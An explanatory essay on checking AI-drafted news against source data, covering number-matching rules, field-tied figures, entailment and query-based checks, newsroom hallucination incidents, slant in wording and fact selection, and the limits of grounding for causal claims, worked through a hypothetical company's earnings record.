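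Schemas are still useful because other software can rely on the format. A newsroom can also use one to reduce copying errors by having the model choose a field name from the record instead of writing the figure itself. Code then inserts the value. This prevents the model from turning $412.0m into $421.0m, though it might still choose net profit where revenue belonged.

### Only telling the model not to invent

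*A Modular Approach to Automated News Generation Using Large Language Models* (Juárez Gambino, García Mendoza and colleagues, 2026) describes the loosest method. The system finds Mexican newspaper articles about an event, a writer selects the relevant ones, and a model writes a new article in Spanish from them. The instructions included "You cannot hallucinate information that is not given".

All five models tested sometimes invented information. GPT-2, the oldest, did so in all 20 of its articles. GPT-4o-mini, the best overall, had inaccuracies in four of 20, including wrong places, dates and people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 were more cautious but mostly repeated the input almost word for word.

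The count for GPT-4o-mini would probably be higher by a stricter standard, because the researchers also rewarded articles for adding relevant information. In one example, the input was a short item about Diego Maradona's heirs, who planned to sue to stop the auction of a trophy. GPT-4o-mini added that the auction had "generated significant interest in the market" and that the family would probably file the suit "in the coming days". It also added the month of Maradona's death, which was correct. The input supports none of these three additions.

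The choice of input seemed to matter more than the instruction. When the researchers gave the model only a few keywords about Iran, Mexico and the 2026 World Cup, it wrote about an upcoming group match between the two teams, which were in different groups. When the prompt included all the retrieved articles, the model called Claudia Sheinbaum the mayor of Mexico City, although she had since become Mexico's president. The retrieved item about her comments did not mention her job, so the old title probably came from the model's training data. The researchers found no errors when a writer had selected the articles. They reported the same pattern across 20 topics but did not publish counts.

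### Sections that have to be filled

Suppose a newsroom's standard format requires a section headed "Why it happened", but the Norfield record contains no information about the cause. A model can state that the record gives no cause, leave out the section or invent a cause, and the format encourages invention.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what models do when a form asks for information that does not exist. The inputs included 40 social-media posts that came with numbers of likes and replies but not the text of any reply. Usman asked 13 models how people were reacting, in three ways. They could answer in prose, in a form with an "insufficient evidence" option, or in a form with required fields and no such option. These are the shares of answers that invented a reaction:

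| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine small open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The prompt in these runs only asked models to fill in the form, so they could still refuse. Haiku refused every time and Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. When Usman used software to enforce the form on five of the open models, they invented reactions in 98–100% of trials. When given an "insufficient evidence" option, they never chose it for the reaction and chose it only 12 times for a less important field about how controversial the post was.

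Telling models not to guess did not reliably prevent invention. In an earlier version of the task, the instruction cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%, but with the required form it made no difference for four of the six models tested, though Usman ran only ten trials for each.

The type of field also affected whether a model invented information. In a second test, models filled in forms about customer calls that nobody had transcribed. When GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a list, it made one up in all 20 trials, for example "frustrated" for a high-priority call. When it had to provide a quotation, it wrote "no quote available" or similar every time. When the forms came with a transcript, all four leading models filled them in correctly.

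These results come from one researcher and invented inputs, and the 100% figure for GPT-5.5 is partly built into the test, since the form left no honest option except refusing. A news section is more like the quotation field than the list of moods, because a model has room to write "Norfield gave no reason for the fall". Usman did not compare news reports with and without a compulsory heading, so the claim that such headings cause models to invent reasons is an inference. It is plausible because most of the models made up a reaction even in prose when the question presupposed one, and the heading "Why it happened" presupposes a known reason.

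The way people score news systems adds to the pressure to include fixed sections. *ScoreRAG* (Lin and Tsai, 2025) retrieves news articles, has a model rate their relevance, and summarises them before writing. A summary of a highly relevant article must contain an "impact assessment", even if the article has none. Two journalists reviewed ten articles each and gave the system an average of 3.83 out of 5, compared with 3.08 for the same task without retrieval. They also scored it significantly higher for accuracy. But we can't tell how much the prescribed summaries contributed, because they were added together with retrieval.

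Under the scoring guide, an article had to cover who, what, when, where, why and how to get full marks for coherence, and be rich in "causes, effects, and key figures" to get full marks for informativeness. An article that left out the cause because no source gave one would lose points on both. An invented cause would lower a separate accuracy score, but only if the judge noticed it.

An "insufficient evidence" option is worth adding, but it works only if the model uses it. Removing the section in code avoids that dependence because the model is never asked to write it. A "why" section can stay where the record has a field for it, as in the badminton tables, which list the reason a player won or lost each rally. For Norfield, the editor could replace "Why it happened" with "What the company said" and "Outlook" with "Company forecast", so that each section covers only information the record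 can contain.

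## Checking the draft by rule and by editor

The record is prepared and the sections are set before the model writes. Software can then compare the draft with the record, and an editor can read the draft.

### The number rule

The simplest check covers only figures. A program picks out every number in the draft and looks for a match in the record. A figure *x* written with *d* decimals passes if some value *a* in the record satisfies

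$$|x - a| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 10^{-d}.$$

The right-hand side is half a unit in the last digit written, which allows for rounding. "$412m" has no decimals, so any value from 411.5 to 412.5 matches it. If the model swaps two digits and writes $421.0m, no value in the Norfield record is close enough, and the draft fails.

Suppose the draft reads "revenue fell 7.0%" when the fall was 8.0%. The sentence passes because the record contains 7.0 as last year's profit margin. The correct sentence, "revenue fell 8.0%", fails against Norfield's original table, which has no 8.0 because nobody had yet calculated the change.

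Storing the calculated changes as fields solves the second problem but makes the first worse, because each added value is another number that a wrong sentence can match. If the rule ignores minus signs, it would now accept a claim that revenue fell by 2%, 5%, 6%, 7%, 21%, 31% or 34%, as well as 8%. False matches are also likely in a log of 450 basketball plays, where almost any small number will appear somewhere.

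Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, applied this rule to a system that monitors industrial sensors and found two texts that passed even though they used a real figure, 40 seconds, for the wrong thing. The rule also misses claims without digits, such as "profit halved", and would accept "revenue rose 8.0%".

### Tying each figure to a field

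The repair is to make the model name the field behind each figure:

```
Revenue fell [change in revenue: 7.0%] from a year earlier.
```

Code finds the formula for that field, recalculates the change from the two revenue figures (−36.0 / 448.0 = −8.04%) and rejects 7.0 because it differs from the result by more than 0.05. It can also compare the verb with the sign and reject "rose" because the change is negative.

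*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a fuller version, designed at the World Bank. Each stored claim has an identifier, an indicator, an entity, a time, a value and a unit, and the model attaches the identifier to the number it writes. The program that displays the text then checks the number against the stored claim and marks it if it passes. The model cannot obtain a mark by writing "verified", and a number without an identifier is left unmarked. The publisher decides how close a match has to be. A drug dose might have to match exactly, while a number in a news story could be allowed some tolerance if the story says "about".

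Solatorio's rounding policy can let a wrong figure pass. The program rounds the figures in the draft and the data to the permitted precision, then compares them. If the policy permits whole percentages and the correct figure is 8.0%, "revenue fell 7.6%" passes because both figures round to 8. The number rule avoids this by using the precision of the figure as written in the draft.

Allowing any calculation is also risky. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a check on AI agents that traces every amount of money to a result the agent received, or to an arithmetic combination of those results. It raised no false alarms in 25 healthy runs. But a similar rule for percentages would accept the claim that Norfield's revenue fell 7.6%, because last year's profit divided by this year's revenue happens to give the same figure (31.4 / 412.0). Each field should therefore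 have its own formula.

The model can still name the wrong field. If it writes "revenue fell" but cites last year's margin of 7.0, the number matches the cited field, so comparing the two won't catch the error. A programmer can prevent this by listing the words allowed with each field, or by having code print the whole phrase "revenue fell 8.0%".

Recalculation can't correct a bad definition either. *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026) describes business reports in which software reruns the query behind each figure and withholds any figure it cannot reproduce. The paper points out that a "net profit" that wrongly included a factory sale would still pass, because rerunning the query checks only the arithmetic.

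### Checking whether a sentence follows

An entailment check covers words as well as numbers. It uses a model that receives a piece of source text and a sentence, and classifies the sentence as following from the source, contradicting it, or neither. It should therefore flag the claim about cautious customers, which the number rule has no way to detect. (An LLM judge can do the same job, with the biases that earlier experiments found.)

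Entailment models are weak at checking ratios and margins, where company news needs them most. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report in *FinGround* that general-purpose models fail on these figures even when they have the right passage, because they don't do the calculation. Their system splits an answer into single claims and sorts them into six types. For a calculated figure, it picks one of 47 formulas, fetches the inputs from the table and recalculates.

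In a test on answers about financial documents, the system's detector found 90.2% of the false claims, but only 71.4% of those with figures within 5% of the true value. Swapping two digits in Norfield's revenue would produce an error in this range, since $421.0m is 2.2% too high. A direct comparison with the revenue field would catch it, so an entailment model should not replace the check on figures.

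Automatic measures can also miss wrong names. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) found that fluent texts with subtly swapped entities could still score quite high.

Models can also get the direction of a result wrong. In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) had models report the results of clinical trials and looked for reports that turned an increase into a decrease or the reverse. In one case, a widely used measure of factual support gave a reversed claim a perfect score because its numbers matched the source. The researchers compared several methods on 120 reports each. Among the reports with a clear direction, 14 (12.0%) were reversed when the model wrote freely and 11 (10.1%) when it also checked and revised its draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

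A third method produced no reversed claims. Before the model wrote anything, code set each claim's source, numbers, direction and how strongly it could be stated, and the model supplied only the connecting prose. The lack of reversals is partly built in, because the code received the correct direction from the dataset. The method was also faster on a separate set of brain-scan reports, taking a median of 77 seconds per report, compared with 295 for checking and revising. When the data already contain the direction, as Norfield's do, it makes more sense to set it in advance than to look for mistakes later.

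### Turning claims into queries

Software can also turn a sentence into a small program and run it on the data. For "Norfield's profit fell faster than its revenue", it could be:

```
def profit_fell_faster(r):
    revenue = r["revenue"] / r["revenue_year_ago"] - 1
    profit = r["net_profit"] / r["net_profit_year_ago"] - 1
    return profit < revenue < 0
```

The changes are −34.4% and −8.0%, so the result is "true". This handles comparisons and counts that a search for matching numbers cannot.

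Eida and colleagues used this method to score the statements that four open models wrote about tables invented by GPT-5.5, each with 5 to 10 columns. For each of its own statements, a model wrote a Python function that returned true or false with a short reason. The model received the column names and its statements but not the table's values, so that it would have to write general code rather than tailor the check to the answer.

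People checked the verdicts on 600 statements from each model and agreed with 91.2% of them overall. The published percentages also show what the code did with true and false statements separately:

| Model | False statements | False ones the code passed | True statements | True ones the code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 262 | 32 | 338 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 148 | 4 | 452 | 46 |
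| GPT-OSS-20B | 46 | 2 | 554 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21 | 1 | 579 | 14 |

Across all four models, 19.9% of the statements were false before the check, compared with only 2.2% of those that passed it. This is a large improvement for a check that needs no human work. The smallest model produced most of the false statements that got through.

Some functions wrongly rejected statements because they treated "most" as "all", so that one exception made the statement false. Others rejected "X or Y" when only one held. In at least eight cases, the function reported finding no violations but returned "false". The pipeline also lost between 5 and 22 of the 100 tables for each model, because the model ran out of room or its code did not work.

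Having the same model write a statement and its test is risky because it may misread a column the same way both times. Some claims also can't be tested against the data. The Norfield record has no field for customers' mood, so no function can check whether they were cautious. A model that has to write a test anyway might check whether revenue fell and approve the claim on that basis. The program should be able to return "cannot check", and a newsroom should treat that result as a failed check.

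### Citations, and what each check misses

Another option is to attach a source to every claim, down to the cell of a table. An editor can then quickly see that "Revenue fell 7.0% [profit margin, a year earlier]" cites a profit margin for a claim about revenue. Code can confirm that the cell exists and contains 7.0, but the sentence may still be wrong. Guo and colleagues found that 23% of table citations pointed to the wrong cells when software had split the documents without following the tables' rows and columns.

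| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number rule | Figures that appear nowhere in the record | Real figures in the wrong place, reversed directions, claims without digits |
| Figure tied to a field | Wrong values and wrong arithmetic | Wrong definitions, and a wrongly named field |
| Entailment model | Plain contradictions, many additions | Ratios, near misses, swapped names |
| Executable query | False comparisons, counts and words such as "most" | Claims with no matching field |
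| Citation | Nothing by itself, but it speeds up a person's check | Sources that exist but do not support the claim |

None of these checks can detect an error in the record itself. All five would have approved AP's story about Netflix's share price.

### When a draft fails

A newsroom could send a failed draft back to the model, but rewriting can introduce new errors. Guo and colleagues checked 300 claims that their system had rewritten and found new errors in 4.1% of them. With an earlier method, 34% of rewrites of calculated figures contained a new hallucination. Guo and colleagues' system can also delete a failed claim instead of rewriting it.

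Klymenko falls back on a template that passes every rule by design, so readers get an acceptable text even if the model writes nonsense or its server is down. For Norfield, the fallback would be the first sentence of the worked example, with revenue "down 8.0% from $448.0m a year earlier".

Replacing single sentences is better than replacing whole stories. In Eida and colleagues' study, even the best model's code rejected 2.4% of true statements. If each story makes ten claims and the errors are independent, about 22% of completely accurate stories would fail at least one check. Replacing those stories would throw away a lot of good writing.

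### What editors check

At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, AI suggests a headline, search terms and other details for about 200 new articles a day, but doesn't write the articles (Trattner, 2026, *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*). A second model checks the suggestions first, and in October 2026 it rejected about one in six across all the newsrooms that use the system. The journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

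The regional daily *Bergens Tidende* publishes another 15 to 20 stories of its own a day, which brings the total to more than 200. It doesn't currently allow AI to write those stories either, but a model produces a short version of each finished one, which the reporter and then an editor check. The paper's development editor guesses that one short version in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed main point, and "almost never" for hallucinations. A member of the AI team at Schibsted Media, which owns both papers, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common", but was talking about AI-generated content in general, so both may be right. Trattner directs a research centre that Schibsted and *Bergens Tidende* help fund.

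Other publishers leave much less time for checking. Waugh (2026) reported in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that one person was producing more than 50 stories a day for the business site. An eight-hour day would allow less than ten minutes to write and check each story.

### Errors that got through

McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, has a tool that rewrites its reporters' stories for different audiences. In April 2026, the *Sacramento Bee* used it for an article about allegations of sexual assault against a member of Congress. According to *Erroneous AI* (Setty, 2026), one sentence merged the experiences of different women. The original story's reporters had reviewed the new version and missed the mistake. The *Bee* removed the line without a correction. A McClatchy executive said an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made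 a statement.

Grounding could have prevented this error only with a more detailed record than most newsrooms keep. If the reporters had stored each statement with an identifier for the woman who made it, a program could have checked the draft's attributions against the record. A check for made-up facts would probably have found nothing, because the details came from real accounts.

The same month, the *New York Times* published a quotation from the Canadian opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, that was actually an AI-generated summary of his views. The quotation described politicians who switch parties as "turncoats", a word he had not used. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) records that the newspaper corrected the article more than two weeks later. A very simple form of grounding would have caught the error, since a program can search a transcript for the exact words of a quotation and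 hold the story if they aren't there.

In two Danish cases, nobody did the check that the newsroom's own rules required. In May 2026 *Berlingske* removed seven paragraphs containing invented experts and quotations. An AI tool was supposed to summarise quotations from an earlier article, but never received the article. Code that stops when the source is empty would have prevented this. A year earlier, *Politiken* printed an AI-generated fact box with false claims about an author's books and prizes. The newspaper already had a tool that wrote fact boxes from its archive, but somebody used an open AI tool instead.

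*Politiken*'s grounding did not help because people could bypass it. The small Norwegian paper *Fjell-Ljom* reached a similar conclusion after testing AI on hundreds of stories. Vold (2026) argues in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* that the newsroom has to control the workflow as well as have a good model.

Software could easily catch some mistakes that a hurried reader might miss. The website London News North ran a story, apparently taken from a Connecticut newspaper, about a school in Enfield becoming flats for older people. Tameez (2026) notes in *A group of AI-generated local news websites* that the school was in Enfield, Connecticut, not the north London district. A knowledge graph gives the two places different identifiers, so a program could have held the story back.

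### The cost of checking, and the habit of trust

*Bergens Tidende*'s development editor estimates that a reporter needs a few seconds to a couple of minutes to check a short version, and three to five minutes to write one. At 15 to 20 stories a day, that would save between a quarter of an hour and an hour and a half, though nobody has timed it.

The check is quick because the reporter has just written the full story. In office work, the checker often has to work out the right answer first. Trattner cites a survey of 3,200 employees in which rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI had saved, though these are people's own estimates and concern longer documents.

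A story written from data is closer to the office case, because no reporter already knows the answer and someone has to compare each sentence with the record. At three minutes a story, checking the 3,000 earnings reports AP produces each quarter would take 150 hours. Citing the data fields behind each sentence would shorten this work, and automatic checks could direct the editor to sentences that no field supports.

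People who know the subject can also miss errors, as the *Sacramento Bee*'s reporters found. Fluent text seems to make people less careful, even when they know the risk. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor and chief executive who blogs about journalism, relied on AI summaries of reports, "trusting they were accurate". A reporter found unverifiable quotations in 15 of 53 posts. The technology site Ars Technica fired its senior AI reporter over quotations invented by ChatGPT. These cases show that experts can be fooled, but we can't tell from them how often it happens.

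Marking numbers as verified may add to the problem. Solatorio cites research suggesting that people often trust a number with a citation even when it is wrong, and warns that readers may take a mark on a figure as approval of the whole text. An editor who sees a tick beside "8.0%" may be less careful in reading the rest of the sentence, which attributes the figure to cautious customers.

Better software could make editors less attentive too. If 1% of stories contain an error, as AP's former vice president estimated for its automated earnings reports, an editor will read about 100 stories to find one error, and it is hard to keep reading carefully when errors are so rare. A newsroom can measure how attentive its editors are by planting known errors in drafts it will not publish and counting how many the editors find, much as Thomson and Reiter did to select their annotators.

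## Interpretation added between verified facts

An editor can verify every figure in the Norfield story and still publish a misleading report, because the words around the figures affect how readers understand them. Interpretation is what a text conveys about the importance, tone, purpose or standing of facts. Standing is whether the text presents something as an established fact, a claim or an opinion. For the last row of this table, suppose the record includes a statement by Ruth Calder, Norfield's chief executive.

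| What the text interprets | Example | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | In a pivotal quarter, revenue fell 8.0%. | Revenue fell 8.0%. |
| Tone | Revenue fell a dismal 8.0%. | Revenue fell 8.0%. |
| Purpose | Seeking to reassure investors, Norfield forecast revenue of $400m to $420m. | Norfield forecast revenue of $400m to $420m. |
| Standing | Norfield's order book is healthy. | Ruth Calder called the order book healthy. |

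A causal claim adds a link between events ("because customers held back"), and a prediction adds an event that has not happened yet. Interpretation is easy to miss because it can leave the recorded events unchanged.

### Right figures, wrong impression

"Norfield's revenue plunged 8.0%" and "Norfield's revenue eased 8.0%" report the same change, but "plunged" suggests a company in trouble, while "eased" suggests a minor setback.

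The choice of comparison can matter as much. If Norfield's revenue in the second quarter was $396.0m, "revenue rose 4.0% from the previous quarter" and "revenue fell 8.0% from a year earlier" are both true. Business reporters usually compare with a year earlier because sales vary with the season, so a story with only the 4.0% rise could present an ordinary seasonal gain as good news.

Leaving out the company's forecast would mislead in the other direction. Norfield expects revenue of $400m to $420m next quarter, and this quarter's $412.0m is inside that range. A story that reports only the falls in revenue and profit could lead readers to expect another steep drop, when the company expects revenue to hold roughly steady. The forecast may be too optimistic, but readers can't judge that if they never see it. Sentence-by-sentence checks won't catch the omission because they test only what the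 draft includes.

*NeuS* (2022), a paper on neutral news summaries, distinguishes lexical bias, which comes from wording, from informational bias, which comes from the choice of information. Choosing information is unavoidable, and Gkatzia (2016), in *Content Selection in Data-to-Text Systems*, describes it as an important part of every data-to-text system. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) defines cherry-picking as presenting only the facts that support one narrative and omitting contrary information that is readily available. Norfield's forecast is readily available because it is in the record.

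### Opinions that lose their speaker

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested how often AI tools add interpretation when a journalist asks about a set of documents. They collected 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. In July and August 2025, they put five queries to ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that retrieves passages and cites them in its answers. The queries ranged from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to a narrow request for the arguments in one court case, point by point, with page numbers for the testimony.

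The researchers ran each query on samples of 10 and 100 documents and on all 300. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it produced 10 responses, while the other tools produced 15 each. One researcher checked all 40 responses sentence by sentence.

| Tool | Responses | With at least one hallucination | Average number in those responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |
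| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |
| All | 40 | 12 (30%) | 3 |

The paper's results section gives 4 of 10 for Gemini and 6 of 15 for ChatGPT, which contradicts its own count of each tool's responses. The table lists 6 of 15 for Gemini and 4 of 10 for ChatGPT, on the assumption that the paper swapped them. The total is then 36 hallucinations, which fits the paper's statement that the five most serious were 14% of the total. Each tool's rate is 40% either way.

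Few of the hallucinations were wrong names or numbers. One common type was an unsupported remark about a source's purpose or audience, such as calling an article "written for a general audience" or a court filing "intended for legal practitioners". A journalist might use these seemingly harmless remarks to decide how much weight to give a document.

In the other pattern, tools reported opinions without attributing them. A senator's view from a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers, and concerns quoted in a news article became the tool's own assertions. Sometimes a tool hedged with "is seen as" without saying who held that view. The same error would turn Ruth Calder's remark into the unattributed statement "Norfield's order book is healthy".

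Hagar and colleagues found several fabricated quotations, so their conclusion that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations" is too strong. In one of the most serious cases, ChatGPT described a TikTok ban as a response to Chinese policy, a claim that does not appear in the document it cited.

Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's lower rate to its citations. This is plausible, but the tools also differ in their underlying models and in how they handle documents, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of citations. The samples are also very small. If NotebookLM were no better than the other two, a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The study covers one topic and relies on one annotator, and they describe the findings as directional.

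A much larger study found the same errors. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) had journalists at public broadcasters rate 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found that 6% of the answers had significant problems distinguishing opinion from fact. Copilot, for example, stated as fact that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history", a view that a Czech politician had expressed in an interview.

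The journalists also checked whether the assistants had added value judgements to claims they attributed to the broadcasters. They found significant cases in 141 of the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcasters' content (6%). Perplexity described Donald Trump's tariff formula as "politically motivated", a phrase that was in neither of the sources it cited. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's Viktor Orbán, but SVT had only reported on the criticism.

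The share of answers that presented opinions as fact ranged from 1% at one broadcaster to 17% at another, probably in part because some newsrooms marked more strictly than others. The assistants were searching the web, so these rates don't apply to a model that writes from a fixed record.

### Slant in the choice of facts

The same journalists found significant problems with missing context in 14% of the answers, more than twice the rate for opinions presented as fact. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024. Both numbers were in its source, so the sentence would pass a rule that only checks whether numbers appear there. But scientists had recorded 219 disasters, had enough information to study only 29, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. The true share is 86% of the events studied, while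 ChatGPT's sentence implies 11%.

The best evidence of slant in text written from data comes from charts. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *From Charts to Fair Narratives*, removed the country names from 100 charts of figures such as unemployment. They asked six models for a summary and an opinion of each chart, each time telling the model that the data came from a particular country, chosen from a set of 60. Only the country's name changed, so any consistent difference in the text had to come from the name.

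Gemini 1.5 Flash described a chart on which unemployment fluctuated slightly but fell overall. It emphasised the fall when told that the country was Australia, but when told that it was South Sudan, it emphasised the fluctuations and called them "alarming". Another model scored how positive each text was. The scores for GPT-4o-mini's texts differed significantly in 44.5% of the 1,770 possible pairs of countries, compared with 14.6% for Qwen2-VL, the most consistent model, and about 5% expected by chance. Four of the six models wrote significantly more positively about rich countries than about poor ones.

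Some of these differences may be legitimate, because the same birth rate can mean different things in different countries. The prompt also asked for an opinion, which a news prompt normally wouldn't, and all six models were from 2024 and either small or cheap. But the unemployment example shows that a name can affect both the facts and the adjectives a model chooses.

To reduce the differences, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that the country was "working very hard" to improve. The share of differing pairs fell from 44.5% to 24.2% for GPT-4o-mini but rose from 28.5% to 37.2% for Claude 3 Haiku. A newsroom could not use this method because the added claim is unverified. A better method would be to give the model a placeholder and have code insert "Norfield Tools" afterwards, although a model might still recognise a famous company from its figures. A programmer can test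 for the problem by running the same record under several names and comparing the drafts.

Slant can also come from the material a newsroom retrieves. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,907 questions about American politics, each with three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They broke the answers into single facts and counted those that appeared in only one outlet's account and might sway readers. On a sample of 500 questions, such facts made up 7.9% to 12.0% of the answers from eight models. Neither newer nor larger models did consistently better. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's leading models.

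A short instruction to be neutral cut the share of slanted facts in Qwen2-7B's answers from 10.0% to 6.7%, but it also cut their coverage of neutral information from 54.0% to 42.8%. Further training against slanted answers lowered the share of slanted facts to 2.4% and coverage to 20.6%. Those answers are a poor example for news writing because they leave out about four-fifths of the neutral information.

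Lai and colleagues also report that the models favoured slanted facts from some political sides over others, but the evidence for this is weak. For each model, the difference between right-leaning and centrist sources was small enough to be due to chance, and people agreed only moderately on which facts were slanted (a kappa of 0.46).

### Why not ban interpretation?

Readers want to know what the figures mean. Few people know whether a 5.0% profit margin is good for a toolmaker, so an accurate story that doesn't tell them is not much use. The BBC and EBU include both facts and opinions in the context that a non-expert may need.

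Human journalists also add interpretation. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, estimated how often one-sentence summaries of BBC articles framed events, for instance by assigning blame or using evaluative words. The rate for human-written summaries was about 53% in political news and 31% in health and science. Many of the larger models, which included GPT-4 and Claude, had higher rates. For an article about donkey and buffalo meat in South African burgers, the human summary reported what a study had found, while a model wrote of "a growing scandal". The rates are approximate because three language models did most of the labelling, and experts agreed with 78% of the "framed" labels in a sample.

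A newsroom that banned all interpretation by models would hold them to a stricter standard than its own staff, but there are reasons to do so. A reporter who calls a quarter "dismal" may have spoken to the company and can defend the word to an editor. A model's habits could also affect many more stories than one reporter's. It seems best to let the model use interpretations that the newsroom has defined and leave the rest to people.

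### Limits on words

A newsroom can use existing journalism to set thresholds for words about size. Smiley, Plachouras and colleagues did this in *When to Plummet and When to Soar* (2016) for a Thomson Reuters product that writes about economic data. They searched 14 million Reuters articles for phrases such as "rocketed up 19 percent" and worked out the middle half of the changes that journalists described with each verb. The program then picked at random among the verbs whose range included the new figure. In a test with 2,000 pairs of sentences, people preferred a verb inside its range to one outside it 66% of the time for falls and 71% for rises.

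Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Verb Selection for Data-to-Text Generation*, published such ranges for the *Wall Street Journal* of 1987 to 1989. They can be applied to Norfield's 8.0% fall in revenue and 34.4% fall in profit:

| Verb | Median change | Middle half of uses | Revenue (8.0%) | Profit (34.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 5.5% | 2.0–8.7% | Allowed | Not allowed |
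| Decline | 8.0% | 4.6–19.0% | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Fall | 8.9% | 4.2–24.0% | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Slide | 15.0% | 5.3–38.7% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Plummet | 31.0% | 19.9–50.0% | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Plunge | 34.1% | 15.1–58.0% | Not allowed | Allowed |

The rule stops the program from writing that revenue plunged. But it allows both "eased" and "slid", which give different impressions, and it forbids "profit fell 34.4%", which is the plainest wording. A newsroom would do better to allow neutral verbs for any change and require a minimum change only for dramatic verbs.

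These ranges describe how journalists use the words, and Zhang and colleagues warn that readers probably vary more in how they understand them. For *SlopeSeeker* (2024), a tool for searching trends in data, researchers measured readers' understanding directly by asking participants to match trend words and phrases to arrows of different slopes.

If no threshold defines an adjective, a calculated comparison can replace it. "The lowest margin in five years" conveys more than "a dismal margin", and code can check it if the data covers those five years.

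### Attribution and labelled analysis

Storing each statement with its speaker could have prevented the *Sacramento Bee*'s error and would also let code detect that Calder's name had been dropped. Hagar and colleagues similarly recommend that tools keep the speaker attached at every step and reject output they cannot trace to a source. These safeguards would not help a tool choose which speakers to include. Copilot, for example, used an article about a radio debate but reported only one side.

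Fields that belong together need the same treatment. If the record stores "25 of the 29 disasters studied" as one unit, the model is less likely to pair the 25 with 219. Norfield's specification can require any story that reports the fall in revenue to include the forecast, so that a story without it fails a check.

Some judgements, such as whether Norfield's results matter to the rest of the industry, can't be checked against a threshold or attributed to a speaker. A newsroom can put these in a separate passage labelled as analysis that names the journalist responsible and gives the facts behind each judgement. Hagar and colleagues also recommend marking interpretation separately from extracted facts, but they did not test whether it helps. Labelling a judgement as analysis does not supply evidence for it, so if a model drafts the passage, the named journalist has to be willing to defend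 every judgement in it. Checking those judgements may take as long as writing the passage.

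## Explaining why something happened

Readers who learn that Norfield's revenue fell by $36.0m will want to know why. If the record includes a statement by Ruth Calder that demand was weak, the story can report weak demand as a stated cause, meaning one that a named source gives and that is in the record. The cautious customers are an inferred cause, because the model supplied them and they aren't in the record.

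Grounding can show that Calder gave weak demand as the reason. The argument that it can't vouch for an inferred cause has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A record of values fits several causal histories.
2. The record supports a cause only if that cause is at work in all of those histories.
3. A model that has to say why something happened picks one history from its general knowledge.
4. So grounding the model in that record can't certify its answer.

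The answer may still be right, but the record gives an editor no way to find out.

### Two quarters with the same figures

Suppose Norfield sold 4.48 million tools a year ago at an average price of $100. Subtracting net profit from revenue gives its costs, including tax. Here are two ways to arrive at this year's results:

| | A year earlier | This year: lost contract | This year: price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
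| Tools sold | 4.48m | 4.12m | 4.48m |
| Average price | $100.00 | $100.00 | $91.96 |
| Revenue | $448.0m | $412.0m | $412.0m |
| Costs | $416.6m | $391.4m | $391.4m |
| Net profit | $31.4m | $20.6m | $20.6m |

Two different histories could produce the same record for Norfield. In the first, a chain of hardware shops ended a contract worth $36.0m a quarter, and Norfield saved $25.2m by making fewer tools. In the second, Norfield kept every customer but cut its prices by 8.0%, and cheaper steel saved it the same $25.2m. The record is identical in both cases because it has no fields for tools sold or average price. It therefore doesn't support the sentence "Revenue fell because Norfield lost a contract", which is true in the first history and false in the second.

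A field for the number of tools sold would distinguish these two histories, but not the lost contract from a flooded warehouse, since both reduce the number sold. Each new field rules out some histories but rarely leaves only one.

Unsupported claims about causes are common in writing about data. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026) sorts the errors in a collection of data narratives by type, and mistakes about causes were the most frequent. These mistakes typically consisted of treating two things that moved together, or happened one after the other, as cause and effect.

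### Records that settle a cause

Some records do contain causes, as the badminton tables did for each rally, and a model only has to copy them.

Other records describe single events in enough detail to supply much of the explanation. If Norfield's record broke revenue down by customer, it might show that the hardware chain spent $36.0m a year ago and nothing this quarter, while all other customers spent the same as before. "One customer accounted for the whole fall" would then follow by arithmetic, but the record still wouldn't explain why the chain left.

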